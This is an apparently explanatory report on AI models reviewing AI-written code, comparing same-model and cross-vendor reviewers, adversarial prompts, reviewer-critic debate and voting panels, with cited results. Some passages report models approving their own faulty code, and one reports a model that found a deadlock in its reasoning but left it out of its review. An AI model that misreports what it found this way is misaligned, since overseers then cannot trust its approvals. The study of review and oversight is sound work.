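| Material | What it helps the reviewer detect | What it may carry over from the author |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and acceptance criteria, word for word | A change that works but does the wrong thing | Nothing |
| The author model's summary of the request | The same, if the summary is accurate | Any misreading of the request |
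| The user's later decisions in the conversation | Departures from those decisions | Little, if the author's replies stay out |
| The diff and read-only access to the project | Defects in the change and conflicts with other code | Claims in code comments |
| The author model's diagnosis and reasoning | Gaps in its argument | The assumption that caused the defect |

The difference between the first two rows is easy to overlook. When an author's session starts a review sub-agent, it may write that agent's instructions itself. An instruction such as "Check this safe retry for failed payments" already contains the mistake, since some of those payments succeeded. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which software generates the pull request's details and an AI reviewer then retrieves them with the linked issue. The issue is a better source for the requirements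 if a person wrote it before the agent began work.

The user's later decisions matter because requirements change during a session. A developer might tell the agent halfway through that the payment service recognises repeated requests and charges the customer only once. Retrying a payment is then safe, but a reviewer without that message would wrongly report the retry as a bug. The reviewer needs the developer's statement, which it can check against the service's documentation, but not the agent's reply that the design is therefore correct.

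Extra information does not always improve a review, even when it contains none of the author's opinions. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests and found that they reviewed worse with prepared information about the surrounding code than with the diff alone. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that fresh reviewers given the original prompt did no better than those without it. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), an automatic search often supplied irrelevant code, and reviewers then reliably caught only the problems visible in the diff, such as spelling errors. *AACR-Bench* recommends letting the reviewer look up what it needs, which is consistent with giving it read-only access to the project. There is still a case for stating the requirements, but these results are a reason to keep them short.

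The author can also give its reasons after the reviewer's first pass. Under the procedure in the UT Austin slides, the reviewer writes down its findings, and the author model then answers each one. If the author rejects a finding, it must give evidence, such as the name of a test that covers the case, and the reviewer checks that evidence in the next round. The author can still correct a false alarm, but its reasons can't determine which problems the reviewer initially looks for.

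### What a fresh context leaves in place

A new session removes the turn that shows the model wrote the patch, along with the author's plan, explanations and statement that the work is complete. The model still has the same weights and any blind spots that come with them.

The evidence differs widely on how much of the problem then remains. GPT-5 achieved an AUROC of 0.99 when judging its own patches in a new context, which suggests that it could recognise nearly all of its failures there. Shared weights would hardly matter if that held generally. But when Tsui took mathematical and factual errors from models' own output and moved them into the user's turn, the models still left about nine-tenths or more uncorrected. Tsui's test was harder in one respect, because the model had to produce the right answer, whereas a reviewer may only need to object.

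Ranking patches is also easier than reviewing them, because a model can give a failing patch a lower score for looking incomplete without being able to name the defect. In *SWE-PRBench*, models had to report the problems that human reviewers had raised, and none found more than 31% of them. In the Java study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo approved many of its own faulty functions even though it saw only the code and the task.

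A fresh session helps catch the double charge only if the model can recognize that a payment may succeed without a reply, but failed to do so while justifying its design. A developer who sees only an approval can't tell whether the code is sound or the model never learned to check for that case.

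## Does a reviewer from another vendor find more?

A reviewer from another vendor has different weights from the author model, but it also has different skills. Suppose a team has Claude write its code, adds a GPT reviewer and finds more real bugs. GPT may be catching bugs in Claude's blind spots, or it may be better at reviewing all code. This capability confound affects which reviewer the team should use. If the gain comes from the difference between the models, the team should choose each reviewer according to which model wrote the change. If GPT is just the better reviewer, it should also review code written by GPT.

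### A comparison that cancels out skill

Having models A and B each review both models' code can separate the two explanations. The crossed contrast turns the four results into one number. It is the mean recall (one minus the miss rate) of the two cross-vendor reviews minus the mean recall of the two same-model reviews:

contrast = ½ × [recall(A on B's code) + recall(B on A's code)] − ½ × [recall(A on A's code) + recall(B on B's code)]

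Both halves of the contrast contain one review by A and one by B, and both contain one review of A's code and one of B's. If A's recall is always 10 points higher than B's, both halves rise by the same amount and the contrast does not change. It also does not change if the bugs in A's code are harder to find. The table shows invented recall figures for a case where both are true and neither model has particular trouble finding bugs in its own code.

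| | Reviewed by A | Reviewed by B |
|---|---|---|
| A's code | 60% | 50% |
| B's code | 66% | 56% |

The cross-vendor mean is (66 + 50) / 2 = 58% and the same-model mean is (60 + 56) / 2 = 58%, so the contrast is zero. A team that tested only B's code would see the other vendor's reviewer score 10 points higher and might attribute this to its different training, but testing only A's code would show the other vendor's reviewer scoring 10 points lower. If each model also missed a further 8% of the bugs in its own code, the same-model mean would drop to 50% and the contrast would be 8 points.

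The contrast also equals half the difference between A's lead over B on B's code and its lead on A's code. It therefore removes a constant gap in skill, but not one that widens on harder code. Suppose A's code contains hard bugs, of which A finds 50% and B 20%, while B's code contains easy ones, of which A finds 90% and B 85%. The contrast is (5 − 30) / 2 = −12.5 points, even though each model's detection rate depends on how hard the bugs are, not on who wrote them.

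### Two models on contest problems

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in all four pairings of writer and reviewer. They used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests, all published after the models' training data ended. The writer produced a Python program. The reviewer then received the problem and the draft and returned a final program, which could be the unchanged draft if it found nothing wrong. The reviewer could not run any code, a setup the researchers call static review.

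| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

The cross-vendor pairings passed 104 and 96 tasks, an average of 86.2%. The same-model pairings passed 98 and 106, an average of 87.9%. The cross-vendor average was 1.7 points lower, so a reviewer from the other vendor brought no overall benefit.

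A difference this small could easily be chance. On Claude's drafts, only same-model review succeeded in 12 cases, and only cross-vendor review succeeded in 2. On GPT-5.5's drafts, cross-vendor review succeeded on 6 more tasks than same-model review, so there must be at least 6 tasks where only cross-vendor review succeeded. The most uneven split these results allow is therefore 12 to 8 in favor of same-model review, and 20 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about half the time.

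The choice of reviewer mattered more than whether it matched the author. The final programs passed 90.5% of the time with Claude as reviewer and 83.6% with GPT-5.5. On GPT-5.5's drafts, the pass rate was 89.7% after Claude's review and 84.5% after self-review, which taken alone would look like a benefit of diversity. On Claude's drafts, the pass rate was 82.8% after GPT-5.5's review, compared with 91.4% after self-review, and was significantly lower than with no review.

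Cross-vendor reviewers fixed more failing drafts than same-model reviewers did, but they also broke more passing ones. They fixed 29 of the 43 failing drafts and broke 18 of the 189 passing ones, while same-model reviewers fixed 24 and broke 9. Most of the cross-vendor breakages happened when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct method for finding the median of a moving window with a different data structure, and the new program failed the hidden tests. Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to start over when it is unsure, whereas Claude repairs one part and keeps the rest, but they did not measure how often either model does this.

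The instructions may have encouraged such rewrites, because the reviewer always had to return a program and never separately decided whether to intervene. On a pull request, a reviewer usually leaves a comment instead, and a mistaken comment causes a regression only if somebody acts on it.

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 faulty programs after rereading them, so its weights can't have prevented it from solving those problems. That is encouraging, but some of the repairs may have had little to do with review. The experiment had no condition in which a model tried the problem again without seeing the draft, and a second attempt would presumably have solved some of them too. At least one fix, by Claude, removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the program, a fault that any test run would have exposed.

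Claude had less to gain from review. It spent an average of 86 seconds on each draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, and the researchers think it had already caught most of the errors a reviewer could find. They cite earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, in which the benefit of repair depended on whether the repairing model was stronger than the one that wrote the draft. In this experiment, Claude working alone passed at least as many tasks as any arrangement with a reviewer, and it cost $0.23 per task, compared with $0.31 to $0.44 with review. A team that could choose its author model would have done better to switch from GPT-5.5 to Claude than to add either reviewer.

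### The same two models on pull requests

The most direct evidence in favour of cross-vendor review comes from Greptile, a company that sells AI code review. Caridad (2026), a member of its research team, collected 500 pull requests written by Claude Code and 500 written by Codex for *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*. Caridad identified which tool wrote each one from traces such as a co-author line in a commit message or a prefix in a title. To establish which bugs were real, Caridad examined the tone of comments on these pull requests, the votes they received and the later history of the code, which produced about 1,500 verified comments.

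Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed every pull request three times, using the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex. A language model matched their reports against the list, and the published results cover only high-severity bugs. The two reviewers found 60.0% and 62.0% of the listed bugs in each other's code, but 53.7% and 50.5% in their own. On average, that is 61.0% for cross-vendor review and 52.1% for same-model review, a difference of 8.9 percentage points. At these rates, out of 100 serious bugs, a same-model reviewer would miss about 48 and a cross-vendor reviewer about 39.

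Caridad gives no margins of error and no count of the high-severity bugs. If each set had 200, the contrast would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance alone.

According to Caridad, each model tends to miss the kinds of bug that it writes most often. Missing or wrong behaviour, for example, accounts for 35.1% of the bugs in Claude's pull requests and 24.2% in Codex's, and GPT-5.5 finds more of these bugs than Claude does (69.0% compared with 63.3%). But in the published figures, differences between the eight categories explain very little of the 8.9-point effect. If each reviewer had the same recall in a category whoever wrote the code, the different mix of bugs would produce a contrast of only about 0.6 points. This calculation is approximate because the category shares may include less serious bugs, but most of the effect must still come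 from differences within categories or from how Caridad collected the data. For instance, Claude might notice that GPT-5.5 forgot to handle an empty shopping basket but overlook its own failure to handle a lost payment reply, and both would count as missing behaviour.

The GPT-5.5 results also depend on tuned instructions. At first it posted one or two comments per review, compared with seven or eight from Claude, and its recall was very low. In one example, it identified a deadlock (database operations blocking one another) in its reasoning but left it out of the final review. A miss can therefore mean that a reviewer found the bug but didn't report it. GPT-5.5's recall recovered after Caridad told it to aim for about 7 to 10 comments. The contrast is unaffected if the new instruction raised recall equally on both sets. But if Caridad chose the wording by checking results on these same pull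 requests, it may fit one set better than the other.

The company has a commercial interest in the finding, which it used to launch Model Inversion, a feature that detects whether Claude or Codex wrote a pull request and sends it to the other vendor's model. Caridad describes the feature as experimental and thinks the gap would have been larger a year earlier. The study also doesn't report false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell whether the extra bugs found justify the time spent reading extra comments.

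### Why the two results differ

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as reviewers, so the choice of reviewer models can't explain their opposite results. Part of the explanation is that Greptile counted only the bugs reviewers found, while Xiang and colleagues also counted the damage reviewers did.

Cross-vendor reviewers also did better than same-model reviewers on the contest problems when only fixes are counted. They fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's failing drafts and 30% of Claude's, an average of 54%, while same-model reviewers fixed 64% and 30%, an average of 47%. The difference of about 8 points is close to Greptile's, but it is weak support because Claude wrote only ten failing drafts, and each reviewer fixed three of them. The whole difference comes from GPT-5.5's drafts, where Claude's greater skill could explain it.

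The code also reached the reviewers at different stages. The contest drafts went straight to review, whereas a coding agent has often run tests and checked its own work before it opens a pull request. Suppose an author model writes 100 bugs, of which it always finds 50 on review and never finds the other 50, while another vendor's model finds 60% of either kind. On the raw draft, the author model's recall is 50% and the other model's is 60%. Once the author model has fixed the bugs it finds, only the 50 it never finds remain, so its recall drops to 0% while the other model's stays at 60%.

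If something like this happened in Greptile's data, earlier self-checks would have widened the gap between same-vendor and other-vendor reviewers. The advantage would still be real for a team choosing a reviewer for finished pull requests, but it would be weaker evidence about which model should check a first draft.

Hidden tests give the same result whoever reviewed the program, but these tests covered only self-contained programs with complete problem statements. Greptile's list can include a bug only if a person or an AI tool commented on it, and Caridad doesn't say who wrote the comments. If GPT-5.5 had written most of them, the list would favour GPT-5.5 on both sets, and comparing the sets would cancel out the bias. But if teams that write code with Claude tended to review it with GPT, and vice versa, each set's list would favour the other vendor's reviewer and the bias would remain.

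Real pull requests also tend to start from vaguer instructions than contest problems do. Two vendors' models might interpret vague instructions differently even if they would make the same mistake in a precisely defined algorithm. Xiang and colleagues warn against extending their results to changes that span several files.

The two studies make it plausible that cross-vendor review has somewhat higher recall on agents' pull requests. Only one of them measured the final code, and it found no improvement.

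### One reviewer of each kind, or two of the same

A team can also keep its same-model reviewer and add a second one, since a single reviewer usually misses many issues. *LLM Code Reviews* tested eight model versions from five providers on one software team's work, and no model found more than about 64% of the confirmed issues in code. The team needs to know whether another vendor's model would find more of the remaining issues than a second run of the first reviewer.

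Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* tested this with 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then, in separate sessions, inserted five errors into each, 150 in total. Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google reviewed the altered work in 900 sessions.

The table gives average results for seven of the ten arrangements. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

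| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, session that wrote the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second pass in that session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, sub-agent given the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, new session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
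| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of any single reviewer, but its lead over a new Claude session was not statistically significant. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly below the new Claude session. Using a reviewer from another vendor therefore did not always improve the review, and the results are consistent with a reviewer's skill mattering more than whether it comes from a different vendor.

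The new session also did not do reliably better than the original one. This is weak evidence against fresh-context review, because Claude had inserted the errors outside the original session, so that session was not reviewing its own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias mostly disappeared when models rated patches they had not written.

Only the second pass in the same session scored significantly lower than a new session. This was partly because Claude was instructed to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, so it had reason to leave out errors it had already reported. Counting both passes together is fairer. In the first run, they matched 53 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two new Claude sessions.

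Mixing vendors had a larger effect. One new Claude session and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for the two Claude sessions. The difference was statistically significant, and extra reviewing alone can't explain it because both combinations used two reviews.

Both pairs include the same Claude review, which matched 56 errors on its own. Adding a second Claude review contributed 8 more, and adding GPT-5.4 contributed 29. GPT-5.4 also matched more errors by itself, 64 compared with 37 and 29 for Claude's other two runs. If its findings had overlapped with the first review as heavily as the second Claude review's did, it would have added between 14 and 18. So of the 21 more errors that GPT-5.4 added than the second Claude review, roughly 6 to 10 came from matching more errors overall and the other 11 to 15 from overlapping less with the first review.

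Another comparison strengthens the case that skill plays a role. On the 29 pieces of work for which Song had complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82. The gain of 4.1 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). A team with access to GPT-5.4 might have done nearly as well by running it twice.

The two vendors' models were also far from independent. Claude found 37.3% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 42.7%, so if they were independent, together they would have found 37.3% + 42.7% − (37.3% × 42.7%) = 64%. They actually found 56.7%, because 35 errors were found by both models, where independence predicts 24. Differences in how hard the errors were to find could explain this overlap without any shared lineage, but both models still missed 65 errors.

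On code alone, the ranking of single reviewers reversed. The new Claude session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request and 29.8% without it. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors in code (40.0% compared with 36.7%), but a smaller share of its findings were correct. On tutorials, every cross-vendor arrangement beat every same-model one. The 14-point gain from mixing vendors was measured across all three kinds of material, so it may come mainly from tutorials and scripts. The code results come from ten modules with fifty planted errors.

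Some of the false alarms from other vendors' reviewers came from gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. Song's keyword search linked 187 of the 1,995 to such gaps, and in 136 of those the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. A team that pairs a recent author model with an older reviewer could expect more of these false alarms, for example when a new version of the payment service is missing from the reviewer's training data.

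Song discloses several problems with the data. In one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced the descriptions and excluded the run. The other same-model records have no raw output to check against. Song also excluded 14 failed calls to the other vendors' models.

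Language may have lowered Claude's score in the main comparison, because most of its reviews were in English and the program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords. Across runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude sessions matched between 30.0% and 42.7%. The headline figures are the highest in each range. When Song repeated the comparison with older models on another collection of errors, the mixed pair's advantage was 0.5 points and not significant.

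Claude wrote all the code in Song's study, so the results can't be used to compare how models from different vendors review their own code and each other's. Claude also inserted the mistakes deliberately, so the results can't show whether it has particular trouble finding mistakes it makes naturally.

### GitHub's critic and the missing comparison

GitHub tested its rubber duck critic on SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of large, difficult problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work and GPT-5.4 criticised it. The pair closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

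This percentage measures the gain relative to the gap between the two Claude models:

gap closed = (score of the pair − Sonnet's score) / (Opus's score − Sonnet's score)

If Sonnet solved 40% of the problems and Opus 45%, closing 74.7% of the gap would mean solving 43.7%. GitHub does not give the underlying scores in its announcement. It reports that the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet on problems that involve at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps. It does not state whether this means percentage points.

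The critic found serious bugs. In one project, it caught new code that no longer stored a value three other files still read, which would have broken part of email confirmation without an error message. But GitHub compared the pair only with Claude models working alone. It did not report results for Sonnet reviewed by a second Sonnet, which would show how much any second reading helps, or by Opus, which would show how much a stronger model from the same family helps.

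The contest experiment suggests how much a same-model condition could matter. Without one, Xiang and colleagues would have credited Claude's review with 21 extra passes on GPT-5.5's drafts, but GPT-5.5's own second reading produced 15 of them. The comparison with GitHub's test is loose because GitHub's critic also comments on plans and tests before the code is finished, and advice on a plan can prevent a bug that a later reviewer would otherwise have to find.

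In a later update, GitHub added a Claude critic for sessions that run on GPT models and moved the critic for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. The product now has the two cross-vendor pairings of a crossed experiment, but the update includes no measurements.

GitHub has since made the approach part of Copilot Fusion, which it released in October 2026 and which chooses models automatically. Mynavi News' *GitHub Copilot Fusion一般提供開始、Claude Codeに迫る性能でコストは約半分* (2026) describes a workflow in which a second model checks the first one's answer and the first then revises it. At its highest setting, Fusion scored 60 on a coding index, two points below Claude Code with Opus 5.5, at about half the cost per task. Fusion also sends some tasks to a single model and passes others to a stronger one, so the score can't be attributed to the second model's review.

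### Tests with newer models

Newer tests use more capable reviewers, but none has the full crossed design. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes (57%) that Claude had already passed. That high rate matters to a developer who relies on Claude's approval, but it doesn't establish that the second model had to come from another vendor. A second Claude review might also have found some of those bugs. Developers may be more likely to ask for a second review when a change looks risky, which would raise the rate.

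The same article cites a result that favours same-family review. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and Claude agents do the AI review. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that Anthropic's team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. The process also includes automated tests and a separate security review, so the AI reviewers may account for only part of the improvement. The share of pull requests undone also doesn't capture bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

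Low overlap between vendors' findings does not prove that several vendors are needed, because two runs of the same model can also find different flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports a test in which the security firm Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 search three open-source libraries. Of 121 potential flaws, 100 were each reported by a single model. But Echo ran each model only once, so the test did not measure how much two runs of the same model would differ. In Song's experiment, which counted only reports that matched planted errors, two sessions of one reviewer shared only 52% to 62% of what they found, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions of different vendors' models. Echo's list also included unconfirmed reports. Of the 55 findings that went through automated testing, 42 passed, but the project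 maintainers had not yet confirmed them.

GitHub made the most useful recent comparison, using a benchmark called ReviewBench. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes the benchmark as built from representative pull requests, with several sources of evidence about which issues are real. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 219 proposed changes. At a budget of $3 per review, the two models together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model arrangement.

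The comparison is with the best single-model arrangement at the same cost, so neither extra spending nor the stronger model's skill readily explains the gain. Song's comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews had a similar purpose but was too small to be conclusive. The 4.9-point gain is modest, and its reliability is hard to judge without the number of critical bugs or a margin of error. GitHub also sells the product that combines the models. Still, this result is the best available reason for a buyer who can afford two reviews to choose two vendors.

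The result doesn't show that a model is worse at reviewing its own code. Help Net Security doesn't report which models, if any, wrote the 219 changes, and reviewers from two vendors could complement each other equally well on human-written code. If GitHub identified the model that wrote each change, it could calculate the crossed contrast from reviews it has already run.

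## Adversarial instructions and multiple reviewers

A team that has only one vendor's models can still change the reviewer's instructions, for example from "Review this change" to "Assume this change is broken and find the fault". The reviewer will probably report more problems, but that helps only if some of the extra problems are real defects, such as the double charge.

### Seeing more or complaining more

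Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that a reviewer finds each change suspicious to some degree and objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the suspicion separates defective changes from sound ones. A reviewer with a lower threshold objects more often to both kinds of change, but is no better at telling them apart. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

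d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 90% becomes 1.28. The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and defective changes. A reviewer that guesses has a d′ of 0.

A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 that detects 70% of defects has a false-alarm rate of about 16% (z = 0.52 − 1.5 = −0.98). If a hostile instruction raises detection to 90% only by lowering the reviewer's threshold, the false-alarm rate rises to about 41% (z = 1.28 − 1.5 = −0.22). The table applies these rates to 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, and adds a reviewer that reaches 90% detection through a higher d′.

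| Reviewer | Defects reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (d′ = 1.5) | 70 | 148 | 32% |
| Lower threshold (d′ = 1.5) | 90 | 372 | 19% |
| Better sensitivity (d′ = 2.26) | 90 | 148 | 38% |

Lowering the threshold catches 20 more defects but adds 224 false alarms, about 11 for each extra defect. A team that handles payments might accept that many false alarms. But the last two reviewers get the same score on a test that counts only detected defects. So Greptile's higher recall for GPT-5.5, after an instruction to post more comments, doesn't show that the model became better at recognising bugs.

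### Asking for reasons and repairs

Experiments that vary only how hostile the reviewer's instructions are, and count both missed faults and false alarms, are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which instead varied how much the reviewer had to produce. The study paired a correct solution with a faulty one for each of more than 700 short Python tasks from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Five models judged whether each program met the written requirement, without running it.

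The shortest of the three prompts asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for a brief explanation. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code. The table gives the HumanEval results in that order.

| Model | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% → 59% → 73% | 2.4% → 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% → 34% → 36% | 2.4% → 1.2% → 0.6% |
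| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% → 23% → 34% | 8.5% → 7.3% → 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 87% → 84% | 17.1% → 6.7% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% → 31% → 49% | 6.7% → 14.6% → 4.9% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 correct HumanEval programs instead of 43, and caught the four faulty ones it had accepted before. On MBPP, its rejections of correct code rose from 36% to 88%. If the HumanEval rates held for the 1,000 changes above, developers would receive about 420 more false alarms, and the reviewer would catch two or three more defects.

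Gemini's d′ is about 2.0 on HumanEval and about 1.4 on QuixBugs with both the shortest and the longest prompt. The longer prompt changed its threshold for accepting programs but not its sensitivity. Claude's d′ on HumanEval rose from 2.6 to 2.9, but that rise depends on three faulty programs. The values for Llama and Mistral fell. GPT-4o's d′ can't be calculated for the longest prompt because the model accepted no faulty programs.

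None of the prompts told the model to be hostile. However, the longest one asked for further work only if the reviewer answered no, which may have implied that there was a fault to find. GPT-4o and Claude also rejected about 98% of the faulty HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt, which left little room for improvement. A more demanding prompt might help with subtler defects.

Most of the false alarms were about substance. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48% were claims of a logic error and 14% relied on an invented requirement, while complaints about style or speed were rare. A developer can't dismiss such claims at a glance. On the checkout page, for example, a reviewer might insist that the code must also retry when the bank declines the card.

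A correct rejection could still come with a misleading explanation. When models correctly rejected faulty code, their explanations described the symptom accurately more than 90% of the time but named the right kind of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. GPT-4o judged the explanations, so its errors also affect these figures.

The researchers also tested a remedy that uses the reviewer's proposed fix. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, their filter runs the original and fixed versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. The filter approves the original if both versions pass and behave the same way, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if only the fixed version fails. If the original fails and the fixed version passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the collection's tests and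 lets the model judge again, up to twice.

Averaged over the five models, the filter cut rejections of correct code from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. Acceptance of faulty code rose slightly in most cases. For example, GPT-4o went from accepting none of the faulty HumanEval programs to accepting 1.8%. These results depend on the test suites that came with the tasks. A team with tests as thorough as these could run them on the change and would have much less need of the reviewer's verdict.

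### Specific questions and orders to refute

An instruction could improve sensitivity if it makes the reviewer examine something it would otherwise have skipped. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, describes a 176-line template that one software team gave its reviewers. Its instructions were to trace which code calls the changed function, compare parallel paths through the program and look for side effects that are unsafe to repeat. The last instruction would direct a reviewer to the double charge, whereas a general order to be ruthless would not.

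After the first report, a second prompt instructed the team's reviewers to be more adversarial and to check every claim by direct observation. Each reviewer then overwrote its original report with a revised one, so nobody can calculate what the second prompt added. In Song's experiment, a second pass in the same session matched fewer planted errors than a new session did.

A team can also instruct agents to disprove the reviewer's findings. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. Some agents argued that a suspected vulnerability was real, while others were told to disprove it and saw only the claim, without the reasoning behind it. The process eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Outside maintainers and standards bodies accepted many of the findings that survived, and four received entries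 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

A high elimination rate is not evidence of good judgement, because a reviewer that rejected candidates at random could also achieve it. Agarwal did not measure how many real defects the process discarded, but one case shows that it could discard them. After further argument, the agents unanimously dismissed an overflow in the lcms2 colour library because they believed that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, given the different task of searching for smaller inputs, triggered the overflow with 4.8 kilobytes.

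Reviewers made the opposite error with OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. All ten reviewing agents confirmed a flaw that would have let attackers decrypt messages by observing how the software responded to altered ones. A separate session then compiled the library and ran three test cases. The responses would have differed if the flaw were real, but they were identical. All the agents had wrongly assumed that correctly formatted data meant the software had recovered the right key. An author and reviewer could share a wrong assumption in the same way, such as assuming that a payment was not made because no reply arrived.

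Agarwal also used a critic from another model family, which found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that same-family agents had approved. One person ran the whole campaign and developed the procedure along the way, without testing its parts separately. The campaign therefore doesn't show whether its successes came from the adversarial instructions or from the operator's skill, the choice of targets or the tests.

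### Reviewers that argue with each other

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, compared several ways of organising reviewers that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 105 programming-contest problems, the model passed 77% alone and 77% with one reviewer added in a separate call. It passed 75% with two independent reviewers, and 82% with three reviewers and a fourth agent to combine their reports.

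The best result, 87%, came from one reviewer and one critic. The critic checks the reviewer's report for false findings and omissions, and the two exchange messages until they agree. The author then edits the code. This arrangement could repeat the whole cycle after each edit, but the author with one or two independent reviewers edited only once. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the discussion between reviewer and critic.

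Qiu and Gill tested the reports themselves against human comments on 100 real pull requests and found that the critic made the reports worse. A single reviewer had an F1 of 0.495, two independent reviewers had 0.503, and a reviewer with a critic had 0.457. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a genuine bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic dropped the point, and the report left out the bug. In another case, the critic endorsed the reviewer's vague concerns and added another vague concern.

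The researchers then changed the rules of the argument so that the critic had to agree, cite code that contradicted a finding, or state a concern that it couldn't support with code. If it stated a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that settled the question. The new rules raised F1 to 0.533, the highest of the five arrangements. The improvement may be partly specific to these pull requests, because the researchers wrote the rules after studying failures on the same set.

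A higher F1 doesn't prove better sensitivity either. The reviewer in the earlier example has a d′ of 1.5, and at a detection rate of 70% its F1 is 0.44. If it raises its threshold until it detects only 50% of defects, its F1 rises to 0.48. Requiring evidence could raise F1 in the same way, by removing weak comments, although it also addresses the problem of a critic that backs down without a reason.

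Argument had mixed effects on full coding tasks. On 500 real GitHub issues, adding the reviewer and critic raised the pass rate from 71.6% to 75.2% but used about 4.5 times as much text. On one issue, the critic directed the author to the code that destroyed a setting, which the reviewer had missed. On another, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the task, so the author added code for it and the patch failed its tests. The model working alone had solved that issue with a smaller change.

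### What a panel's votes are worth

If several reviewers vote, shared errors reduce what each extra vote adds. Averaging n independent judgements divides their variance by n. If the errors of any two reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, the variance falls less, and the panel is worth this number of independent judgements:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent reviewers. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so adding more reviewers with the same correlation can't raise it above 2.

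*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, comparing their judgements of whether one sentence follows from another with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models, including several recent ones, that chose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the same quantity for models that labelled products for online shops.

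| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
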